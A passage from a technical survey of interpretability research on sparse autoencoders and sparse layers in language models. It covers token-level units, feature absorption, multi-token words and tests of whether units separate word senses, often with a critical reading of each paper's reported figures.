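Like Heap and colleagues, they used entropy to measure how closely units are tied to particular tokens. Average entropy was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers and above 9 in the early layers of the dense model. The difference is clear, but the typical sparse unit is still far from standing for one word. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 6 corresponds to an even spread over about 400 tokens, and 7 to about 1,100. Some of the drop may follow directly from the rule, which forces each unit to be zero on most tokens.

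A second measure, "semantic entropy", is harder to interpret. Takahashi and colleagues took the tokens that activate a unit most, calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair, and sorted these similarities into 1,000 bins. The entropy is low if most pairs fall into a few bins, whether their similarities are high or low. The sparse layers scored 3.0 to 3.7 and the dense model 4.3 to 4.4, but a set of unrelated words could also score low, because all its pairs might have a similarity near zero.

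The researchers labelled some low-scoring units by hand and added a constant to one unit at a time while the model wrote a story. With the "number" unit raised, the text degenerated into "seventeen", "five" and "fourteen". With the "work" unit raised, the model wrote about a power plant and an engine "being driven by a huge engine", but the published sample doesn't contain the word "work". Both units affect the output, but the second example casts doubt on the "work" label. The unit might track power and machinery, or the added constant might have been large enough to disrupt the text.

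### A dictionary computed from a formula

A TopK model of this kind has no more units than the hidden state has entries. Adding a large learned dictionary to every layer would remove this limit, but would be slow and use a lot of memory. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing the dictionary by calculating each unit's direction from its number.

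In a small example, vectors have four entries and each unit is numbered with two binary digits. The first entry depends on neither digit, the second on the last digit, the third on the first digit, and the fourth on both. An entry is ½ if an even number of the digits it depends on are ones, and −½ otherwise. The Parity-Transformer is named after this even-or-odd test. Unit 01 has the direction (½, −½, ½, −½) and unit 10 has (½, ½, −½, −½), which are perpendicular. With longer numbers, the same method gives many more directions than dimensions. For hidden states with 2,048 entries, Mack and colleagues' formula can produce about four million directions, and no two have a cosine similarity above about 0.04 in absolute value.

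Before each MLP block, the main version of the model encodes a token in these steps:

1. Read the entries of the hidden state, each of which counts as a unit, and keep the 16 with the largest absolute values.
2. For each of these, calculate scores for a fixed group of "child" units, using the dot product of each child's direction with the hidden state.
3. Standardise each score by that unit's running mean and standard deviation, and keep the 32 children with the largest absolute scores.
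4. Add up the directions of all 48 active units, weighted by their scores, and rescale the sum to the length of the original vector.

The MLP block receives only this sum. Standardising the scores keeps a few units from always scoring highest. Without it, as many as 90% of units stopped firing during training.

The directions never change, so the rest of the model has to learn to use them. In contrast, the SAEs with frozen random directions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had to fit a model that was already trained. Not every unit is easy to interpret. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative values of the same unit usually have unrelated meanings, so they label the two separately. The model also scores a child unit only if one of its parents is active, so a unit can stay inactive on a word even when its direction fits the hidden state well.

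Mack and colleagues trained sparse models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Dense models reached roughly the same loss with 2.13 billion tokens at the smaller size and 3 billion at the larger, so the sparse models needed 9.4 and 6.7 times as much data. They also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long per token. Multiplying these ratios gives about 14 times the training time for the smaller model and 8 times for the larger. Mack and colleagues report a range of 8 to 14 times for the larger model, but their tables support only the lower end.

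At layer 12 of the larger model, the built-in units were harder to describe than units added afterwards. Automated scoring gave them 0.796, compared with 0.859 for TopK SAEs on a dense model and 0.891 for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes. Mack and colleagues had included a reconstruction loss in training partly because it raised this score. The built-in units did slightly better when a classifier used only a few units to recognise concepts, scoring 0.802 against 0.786 for TopK and 0.769 for Matryoshka SAEs. They also showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general unit fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead.

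To test whether the units affect predictions, Mack and colleagues took pairs of prompts with different answers and edited one, two or four units to make the first prompt's vector resemble the second's. The tasks included choosing "he" or "she" after an occupation and completing a range of years. The Parity-Transformer switched to the second answer after fewer edits than models with added SAEs, but the counts aren't equivalent because one edit in the Parity-Transformer could replace an active unit with another, while an SAE would need two edits to do the same. The researchers also edited different layers in the two models, and the task with years had only 17 to 23 usable pairs per run.

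They also steered the models towards 100 concepts, such as religion and war. The presence of the concept was scored from 0 to 2, where 0.5 means very subtle hints. The best average score was about 0.23 for the Parity-Transformer and 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE. The Parity-Transformer's text stayed more fluent as they increased the steering strength. But they steered the Parity-Transformer at many layers and the dense model at one, choosing the method that worked best for each.

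### Sparse neurons in the MLP block

The model that Korznikov and colleagues used to test SAEs is itself a design for built-in sparsity. They call it the Sparse Transformer. It has five layers and hidden states of 256 entries, and its MLP block computes

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The units are the block's neurons. Each row of V_in determines when a neuron fires, and the matching column of V_out is the vector it adds to the hidden state. Korznikov and colleagues trained the block on the same kind of children's stories that Tamkin and colleagues used for their smaller model, and reset neurons that had almost stopped firing.

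The researchers calculated the AutoInterp score by detection. GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 random neurons and judged 20 passages for each, half of which activated the neuron.

| Model | Neurons per block | Active per token | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
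| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The score of 0.866 matches the paper's table, and the 43% improvement it reports is relative to the dense model with the same loss. Since random guessing would score 0.5, the percentage understates the difference. Comparison with the dense model of the same width shows that most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than extra neurons. But the paper doesn't compare against an SAE added to a dense model, so its results can't show whether built-in sparsity gives more readable units than this usual method.

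The cost is also visible in the table. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models of different widths and sparsity:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per block divided by 256, and K is the number active per token. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons. That figure compares two sparse models, so it doesn't cover the change from a dense model to a sparse one.

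Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small sets of neurons behind individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, the probability was still about 95% of its original value. With only those 11 set to zero, it fell to about a fifth of its original value. Setting 11 random neurons to zero had almost no effect, but this is a weak comparison because those neurons were probably inactive already. The prompt has about ten tokens, so at most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons can be active on it, and 11 random neurons will usually include none of them. Setting 11 other active neurons to zero would have been a better control.

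One neuron in this set responds to a character's hunger. When the researchers multiplied its activation by −5, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of "spin" and "wonder" rose. The neuron therefore affects the prediction in a way that fits its label. But ReLU never outputs a negative value, so the test puts the model in a state it can't reach by itself.

Of the 16 prompts, 15 needed no more than 50 neurons to keep 95% of the target's probability, with a median of 12. For "mirror", three neurons were enough but not necessary. Removing them left 90% of the probability in place, so the model evidently had other ways to predict the word.

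### What a built-in layer guarantees

Whether the rest of the model has to rely on the sparse code depends on where the layer sits:

| Design | What passes through the sparse layer | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook features | Outputs of attention heads or MLP blocks | The hidden state from earlier layers |
| CRATE | The whole hidden state | Nothing |
| TopK language models | The whole hidden state, except in the last two layers | Nothing in the sparse layers |
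| Parity-Transformer | The input to each MLP block | The hidden state, which attention blocks read directly |
| Sparse Transformer | Activations inside each MLP block | The hidden state and attention outputs |

Removing a unit for "bank" before an MLP block in the Parity-Transformer prevents that block from using the unit, but attention blocks can still read the word from the full hidden state. Mack and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers only the MLP blocks. They also tried placing the sparse layer before attention, which gave a similar loss but less interpretable units.

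Even when a component receives its input only through the sparse code, with no bypass, some active units may have no effect on it. If the component begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W, a unit with direction v and coefficient a contributes aWv, which is zero whenever Wv is zero. Training discourages this because only a few units can be active at once, but it doesn't rule it out.

A unit can be part of the model's computation and still be easy to mislabel, because its meaning can come from the context rather than the token where it fires. Tamkin and colleagues found a unit that fires in passages about fighting, but sometimes on "the" rather than on "quarrel" next to it. Someone who labelled the unit by the word it fires on would call it a unit for "the". They suspect that the model stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. In the Sparse Transformer,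 one neuron fires on the colon or dash before a surprising object, and another on "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing".

Training doesn't push each unit towards a single word either. Takahashi and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and at most 2,048 units per layer, so most tokens can't have their own unit. Sharing units can also reduce the loss. Bricken and colleagues give an example where the loss is lower when a neuron fires on two inputs than when it fires on one. Limiting how many units are active at once still allows one unit to respond to two unrelated words, especially if they rarely appear together. None of the five designs assigns units to words in advance, unlike Backpack models, which give each word its own set of vectors.

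### How far the designs have scaled

The largest of these models is the Parity-Transformer, with 1.3 billion parameters. The largest codebook model has 410 million parameters and the largest CRATE model 81 million, while the Sparse Transformer's MLP blocks contain about 21 million weights. By contrast, researchers have added SAEs to production models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. An added SAE leaves the original model's predictions unchanged unless someone inserts its output into the model's computation, whereas any loss in prediction quality from built-in sparse layers affects every use of the model.

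Mack and colleagues' formula removes one obstacle to training larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, their sparse layers made each training token take 1.22 times as long as in a dense model, while ordinary TopK layers with learned dictionaries took 3.15 times as long. With a larger dictionary, the ordinary version ran out of memory on their hardware. The faster layers still need extra training data, which accounts for most of the added training time. The larger of their two models needed a smaller multiple of the dense model's data than the smaller one, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

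Very wide sparse layers also tend to leave more neurons unused. When Korznikov and colleagues doubled the Sparse Transformer's width to 16,384 neurons per block and kept eight active, the share of dead neurons rose from 3.5% to 22.9%, even though they regularly reset inactive ones.

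## Units that record which token was read

Some SAE units record little more than which token is at the current position, and Heap and colleagues found them even in models with random weights. These units identify the token accurately, but an SAE with many of them has fewer units left for word senses, topics and other information that depends on context.

### Why common tokens get their own units

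*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) traces these units to the text used to train SAEs. Training minimises the average squared error over all tokens, so how much a unit helps depends on how much error it removes and how often. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens and a unit for it removes an error of 1 each time, the average error falls by 0.05. A unit for a subtler pattern might remove an error of 10 on one token in 10,000, which lowers the average by only 0.001.

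Short token sequences are just as unevenly distributed. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence.

Frequency matters partly because hidden states remain recognizably similar to those of single tokens, even in context. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the last hidden state of each of 38,000 prompts with the hidden states that single tokens produce without context. The cosine similarity to the closest single token was very high in every model and layer they tested, and that token was often the last one in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the hidden state at any depth.

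The argument depends mainly on the resemblance between a token's hidden state in context and its hidden state alone. A hidden state contains only one token at the start of a training text, which is about one position in 256 for the SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained. At all other positions, a unit for "the" is useful only because the two states are still much alike.

The resemblance also holds only in squared error. In a longer post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm note that a model predicts much worse from the last few tokens than from the full context. Token identity can thus account for most of a hidden state's length while the rest determines the next word, as in the earlier example with "he" and "she".

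### How many units are tied to tokens?

Dooms and Wilhelm examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. The more common a token was, the more accurately the SAEs reconstructed it and the fewer units they used. The most common tokens each had their own unit, while rarer ones shared a unit with tokens of similar meaning. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the units mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Some units must therefore belong to both groups.

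In one check, they ran each vocabulary item through GPT-2 by itself and found that 76% of the units in the layer 8 SAE fired on at least one. They then tried to predict from these results which tokens would activate each unit in longer text. The token that had activated the unit most strongly was a correct prediction for 39% of the units that fired, or about 30% of the whole dictionary. At least one of the tokens that had activated the unit was correct for 66%, or about half the dictionary.

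Cho and colleagues used stricter criteria and counted only 1.48% of the units in GPT-2 small's SAEs as single-token units. One criterion is the gap between a unit's two highest activations v₁ and v₂,

(v₁ − v₂) / v₁

If a unit reaches 10 on one word and 9 on a similar one, the gap is only 0.1 of the higher value, even if the unit never responds to anything else. Dooms and Wilhelm would count such a unit because it does little more than reconstruct tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of about 25 to 30 largely because they count different things.

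The share of these units also depends on the size of the dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm found that small SAEs have too few units to represent individual tokens, medium ones have units that each cover several tokens, and larger ones have units for specific tokens. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily have more abstract units. The longer post cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that the units of very large SAEs fell into two clusters. About a quarter of the units were in one cluster, and these fire most strongly on select tokens.

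### A separate vector for every token

If token identity is predictable, the SAE doesn't need to spend units on it. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one learned vector r(t) for each vocabulary item t, so that the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = Vz + c + r(t)

where t is the token at the current position. For example, suppose the hidden state for "bank" is (4, 0) without context and (4, 1) in a passage about a river. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct both entries, and nearly all of the squared length comes from the 4. If r("bank") is (4, 0), the units only have to supply (0, 1), which is the part that came from the context.

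The encoder still receives the full hidden state, so a unit can still respond to "bank". But training no longer favours a unit that adds (4, 0), because adding it a second time would increase the error. In the SAEs with a table, fewer than 5% of units fired strongly on any single token read alone.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these tokenized SAEs reached the same reconstruction error with about 25% fewer active units, and matched the final error and added loss of ordinary TopK SAEs 6 to 10 times faster. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, the table reduced the added loss at all three layers tested, for example from 7.6% to 4.5% of the model's normal loss at layer 12. However, those SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, far short of full training.

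Part of the advantage comes from extra parameters. The SAEs being compared all have 12,288 units, but according to the longer post, the table triples the size of the SAE. An ordinary SAE of the same total size could have about 37,000 units. The table adds only about 5% more computation, so the faster training is still a practical gain. Tokenized SAEs also had more dead units than ordinary TopK SAEs, sometimes twice as many. Between 10% and 50% of their units were dead, depending on the layer.

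To find out whether the remaining units were more interesting, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 units from each of five SAEs for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE each unit came from. A complexity score of 1 means a single token and 5 means deep semantics. A consistency score of 1 means no visible pattern and 5 means no exceptions.

| SAE | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 2.5 | 4.1 |
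| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| ReLU with token table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with token table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Complexity rose in both pairs, but Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary because the sample was small. RES-JB scored 2.5 without a token table, so two ordinary SAEs can differ as much as SAEs with and without the table. Dooms and Wilhelm also sorted about 25 units from the tokenized TopK SAE by hand. Only one followed the theme of a whole text, movie storylines. Most of the others responded to parts of words or to short sequences, such as "shown that" and "found that". Even with single tokens removed, the dictionary evidently still records many other local patterns.

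The longer post also discusses some objections. One is that a wide SAE has enough units that wasting some on tokens doesn't matter. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that most researchers were still using about 25,000 units, but public dictionaries have since grown, with up to 128,000 units in *Qwen-Scope*. Another objection is that the method may not work on the outputs of attention or MLP blocks, and they had no answer.

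### Reasoning units that respond to words

It is easy to mistake a unit that responds to a few tokens for one that represents something more abstract. For example, some researchers have looked for units that represent reasoning by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so this comparison would also pick out a unit that responds to one of those words.

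Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using six models and 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 units whose activations differed most between reasoning texts and general web text. They then inserted a few of each unit's most activating tokens into the web text, for example three single tokens or one sequence of three. They measured the change in activation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

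Between 45% and 90% of the units became significantly more active. This range includes units with a d of 0.2, a small effect, and Ma and colleagues used the most effective of several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of units had a d of at least 0.8, conventionally a large effect. Even by this standard, a few words without any reasoning were often enough to activate a supposed reasoning unit.

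Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the units that didn't respond to inserted tokens. For each unit, the model suggested what pattern the unit might be detecting and wrote two kinds of text to test whether it really detected reasoning. Texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning counted as evidence against this if they brought the unit to at least half of its maximum activation. Paraphrases of reasoning passages that had activated the unit counted as evidence against it if activation fell below 5% of the maximum. Ma and colleagues judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning unit. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

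This standard is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and a unit that usually follows a meaning could still have three exceptions. The result also applies only to single units. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning could be spread over many units or mixed with verbal cues in the same unit.

They also give a mathematical reason why sparse codes might favour cues. Suppose the hidden states in reasoning texts always contain a cue direction with a coefficient of 1. They also contain a part that varies with the wording, which has length 1 and is spread evenly over 400 other directions, so each of those has a coefficient of 1/√400, or 0.05. With λ at 0.2, the L1 penalty shrinks every coefficient by 0.1 and sets those smaller than 0.1 to zero. The code therefore keeps 0.9 of the cue and none of the varying part, although both were equally large.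 This calculation assumes a fixed dictionary of perpendicular directions, so it illustrates the bias but doesn't establish how strong it is in a trained SAE.

### One code for a whole passage

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, try to avoid token units by changing what the SAE encodes. Their "Mean-Chunk" SAE encodes and reconstructs the average hidden state of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging weakens anything that occurs at only one position. In a passage of 64 tokens, a direction with a coefficient of 8 on a single "wait" and zero elsewhere averages 0.125, while a direction with a coefficient of 1 on every token averages 1.

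The "Cross-Chunk" SAE also receives an average, but it is trained to predict the average of the neighbouring passage in the same document. The model processes the two passages separately, so the input contains nothing from the neighbouring passage. The subject the passages share helps with the prediction, but a particular word in one passage often doesn't.

Wang and colleagues compared these with two SAEs that encode single tokens. All were trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B with the same billion tokens of text, and each had 65,536 units, of which 128 were active on average. Temporal, one of the token-level SAEs, was also trained to give neighbouring tokens similar codes.

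| Test | Best passage-level SAE | Token-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Random units that follow a high-level concept | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (BatchTopK) |
| Backtracking detected after removal of cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | Under 5% (both) |
| Matching passage among the top five search results | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (Temporal) |

To pass the first test, a unit had to respond to the same concept in at least six of ten strongly activating passages, and a simple rule about wording could not be enough to explain its responses. Units that respond to particular words fail by definition, so the 17.2% pass rate doesn't mean that the other units are faulty. About two thirds of the Mean-Chunk units also failed, which is plausible because an average still contains information about wording and formatting.

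For the second test, the researchers chose one unit from each SAE for backtracking, or abandoning one plan and trying another. A sentence about a blocked route can express this without "wait", and the word can also appear where no plan changes, as in "Please wait by the entrance". On the original passages, with their usual wording, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall across all the kinds of reasoning tested. The token-level units had apparently been relying on the cue words, much like the units Ma and colleagues tested.

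A passage has only one code, which is a drawback for studying words. The code can show that a text is about volcanoes, but not which word activated the unit or whether "bank" has different codes in two places.

### Word units as search terms

Some tasks need units that record words. A search engine, for example, has to find documents that mention a particular name as well as documents on the right subject. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the token vectors of three dense retrievers, which are models that turn queries and documents into vectors and compare them. Each SAE had 32,768 units, with 16 active per token, and they used these units as if they were words in a search index.

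They add up each unit's activations over a document, take the square root, and treat the result as the number of times a word occurs. They then apply BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. Repeated occurrences raise the score by less and less, and rare terms count for more. The weight for rarity is

ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term. In a collection of one million documents, a unit active in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and one active in 100,000 has a weight of 2.2.

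This works because the units have roughly the same frequency pattern as words, with a few active almost everywhere and many rarely active. Clavié and colleagues tested the method on BEIR, a group of 15 search datasets, and on LIMIT, a simple task designed to be hard for models that compress a document into one vector. The BEIR scores below measure how well the top ten results are ranked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LIMIT figures are the share of relevant documents among the top 20.

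| Model | BEIR, usual scoring | BEIR, SAE units | LIMIT, usual scoring | LIMIT, SAE units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 2.7% | 51.0% |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 | – | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| BM25 on ordinary words | 0.419 | – | 94.9% | – |

The gain was large for Contriever, an older model, and negligible for Nomic. Contriever's score on LIMIT rose about 19-fold, although the paper's text reports an increase of more than 25-fold. GTE-ModernColBERT, which already keeps a vector for every token, did worse with SAE units on both tests. With an ordinary BERT not trained for search, the BEIR score was only 0.245, so an SAE can't make a good index from every model's hidden states.

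Gemini 3 Pro sorted the units into three kinds. About a third responded to a particular word regardless of context, such as unit 4384, which responds to "bridge" in "Covered Bridge" and "Mount Hope Bridge". About 10% responded to close synonyms, such as "buy" and "purchase", and the rest responded to broad topics, such as archaeology. The researchers reviewed 500 of these classifications and agreed with all of them.

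The search results show that the units carry useful information about words and topics. Because BM25 does the scoring instead of the retriever's own vector comparison, the results don't establish that the retrievers use those units.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that units which seem to record a property of tokens often fail to fire when the property is present, and that the sparsity penalty causes these failures.

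Suppose the hidden state for the word "short" is s + w, where s is a direction for "starts with S" and w is a perpendicular direction for everything else about the word, both of length one. An SAE can represent this state with two units, each with a coefficient of 1, giving an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 2. But it could instead give the "short" unit the direction (s + w)/√2 and a coefficient of √2. The reconstruction is the same, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 norm of about 1.41, so both penalties favour the combined unit.

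The unit for "starts with S" must now be zero on "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice. Encoder weights of s − w can achieve this. The unit's value is then 1 − 1 = 0 on "short", and 1 on another S-word whose hidden state is s plus some other perpendicular direction. The unit's direction still matches "starts with S" perfectly, but the unit now activates only on S-words other than "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

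The same effect appeared in artificial data made from four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four units recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with a more common one, the unit for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. The other two units were unaffected.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several narrower units replace a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation unit that splits into units for commas, full stops and question marks. Chanin and colleagues found separate units for lowercase and uppercase L at the start of a token. Splitting is easy to notice and may do no harm, because the narrower units together still cover every case. With absorption, the general unit remains and looks reliable, but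 it unexpectedly misses some cases.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the same word for nearly the opposite case, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" lose their own units and share one for fruit. They calculate when this is cheaper under an L0 penalty. Suppose k of the specific features are active at once, and each has a part of length α that the shared direction leaves out. Separate units cost kλ and leave no error. The shared unit costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared unit is therefore cheaper when

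λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two active features and α at 0.3, the threshold is 0.18. In tests on artificial data, the change happened within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. With only one active feature there is no threshold, because a unit for "apple" adds no more to the sparsity penalty than a unit for fruit and leaves less error. The formula therefore applies to features that occur together, not to features that exclude each other, such as the identity of the word at a position.

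### The first-letter experiment

Spelling is a convenient test because the correct answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear classifier for each letter on the hidden state at that word, then looked for the SAE unit that best matched each classifier.

No SAE unit did as well as the classifiers on average. Sparser SAEs (those with lower L0) tended to have units that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while denser SAEs had units that caught more words but raised more false alarms.

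In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 units and an L0 of 59, unit 6510 detected words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most S-words but not on "short", even though the classifier recognised "short" as an S-word and the model could spell it. Unit 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of unit 6510's. But its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

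Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model got the letter from unit 1085. Removing that unit reduced the score for S, relative to the other letters, far more than removing any other unit. Removing it had no significant effect once they had taken out its S direction. The model was therefore using the letter even though the unit labelled "starts with S" was inactive.

To measure how common this is, they looked for words where the classifier recognised the first letter but none of that letter's units fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other unit had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction was at least slightly similar to the classifier's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the classifier got right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and several of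 their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in sparser and wider SAEs.

These rates are probably too low. The measure misses cases where several units together encode the letter or where the general unit fires only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the original word's representation has little effect.

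SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a score for absorption. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the general unit misses three of ten words and other units cover those three, so the score is 30%. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the first-letter test to GPT-2 and adds families of concepts. It also measures partial absorption, in which the main units supply only part of the letter's direction and other units supply the rest.

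### Attempts at repair

Changing the size or sparsity of an SAE doesn't solve the problem, because the combined unit still gives a lower training loss wherever one feature always accompanies another. A fix has to increase the loss when the general unit fails to activate even though its feature is present.

Matryoshka SAEs do this by training nested groups of units, from a small first group up to the full dictionary, so that each group reconstructs the hidden state as well as it can on its own. Suppose the unit for "starts with S" is in the first group and the unit for "short" is not. On the hidden state s + w, the first group leaves an error of 1 if the S unit fires and 2 if it doesn't. If this difference outweighs the sparsity penalty, the S unit should fire on "short", and the later unit only has to add w.

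*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on artificial data similar to that of Chanin and colleagues. The ordinary SAE's general units did not activate when a more specific feature was active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features. The method relies on general features ending up in the early groups. Common general features have an advantage there because they reduce the error on more tokens, but rare ones might lack this advantage.

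A token table could have the opposite effect. A token's first letter never changes, so in Dooms and Wilhelm's table the vectors for "short" and every other S-word can each contain the whole S direction. An SAE with such a table would then gain little from learning a unit for "starts with S". This would remove the misleading unit, but anyone studying spelling would have to look in the table instead.

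### Words made of several tokens

Chanin and colleagues tested only words that are single tokens, and Cho and colleagues likewise looked for units dominated by one vocabulary item. But many words and most names are split into several tokens.

Many names besides "Golden Gate Bridge" end in "Bridge". A unit like Clavié and colleagues' unit 4384, which responds to "bridge" in any name, would probably fire on "Golden Gate Bridge" without identifying the landmark. If "Bridge" is one token, Dooms and Wilhelm's table would add the same vector for it in "Golden Gate Bridge" as in "Mount Hope Bridge". The information that distinguishes the two names has to reach the last position from the earlier words through attention, so a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge is possible only in a layer where this has already happened.

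Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that Llama 2 7B combines such pieces into a word at the word's last token. If "unhappiness" is split into "un", "h" and "appiness", for example, the hidden state at "appiness" comes to represent the whole word.

One experiment tested whether models distinguish words from arbitrary token sequences, using 10,000 words of two to four tokens and nonwords made by shuffling the tokens. A simple classifier, given the hidden state at the last token, told the two apart with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Its accuracy was at most 61% at the second-to-last token. The model thus seems to recognise a complete word, not just tokens that often occur together.

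They also split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the embeddings of all vocabulary items. At layer 15, the original word was the closest match more than 80% of the time. When they introduced typing errors instead, the figure was about 40%.

A word like "unhappiness" has no embedding of its own to compare with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the tokens of the word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of words, it failed with hidden states from every layer. The model may not represent those words as units, or it may be unable to use the representation in the new prompt.

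Attention and MLP blocks both seem to help combine a word's tokens. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a word attended more to the tokens before it than a single-token word did, and in later layers it attended less. For 85% of the words, an MLP block then added a vector that promotes the word's meaning, before the full word could be read from the hidden state. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs of the attention step in GPT-2's weights alone, where some attention heads link the second half of "sapiens" to the first.

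Models need more layers to assemble words that are split into more tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) split known words into two to six tokens and replaced the hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time, to find when it contained the whole word. By its measure, assembly was 80% complete by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The third token added about three layers, and each later token added less than one. Distance from the last token also mattered. Three-token words that differed only in the middle token reached 80% by layer 3, and those that differed in the first token reached it by layer 5.

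These experiments show that a hidden state can contain a whole word, but none used a sparse code, so they don't show that an SAE has a unit for that word. They do suggest looking for one at the word's last token, a few layers into the model. At the embedding layer, an SAE can only find units for "un", "h" and "appiness". Even in later layers, a unit may fire only on "appiness" or "Bridge", so a researcher needs the preceding text to see what it represents.

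Absorption could also affect names. Every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is a mention of a bridge, just as every "short" is a word that starts with S. An SAE with a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge could therefore include the bridge direction in that unit and leave the general bridge unit inactive on those mentions. A search for texts about bridges that relied on the general unit would then miss the Golden Gate Bridge.

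## Whether active units separate the senses of a word

GPT-2 uses the same single token for "space" whether it means the region beyond the atmosphere or a gap between someone's teeth. If an SAE's units depend only on the token, both uses will activate the same units. If they depend on meaning, the active set should change between a sentence about outer space and one about a gap, but stay much the same between two sentences about gaps. A test has to make both comparisons, because a code that never changes would pass the second and a code that changes at random would pass the first.

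### Comparing the most active unit

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built PS-Eval to test whether active units separate the senses of a word. It uses pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset that records whether a shared word has the same meaning in both. The researchers kept 1,112 pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half.

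For each sentence, they encoded the hidden state at the shared word and noted which unit had the highest activation. They then sorted the pairs into four groups:

| | Word has the same meaning | Word has different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top unit | True positive | False positive |
| Different top units | False negative | True negative |

Precision is the share of pairs with the same top unit that have the same meaning. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top unit, and F1 combines the two. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top units.

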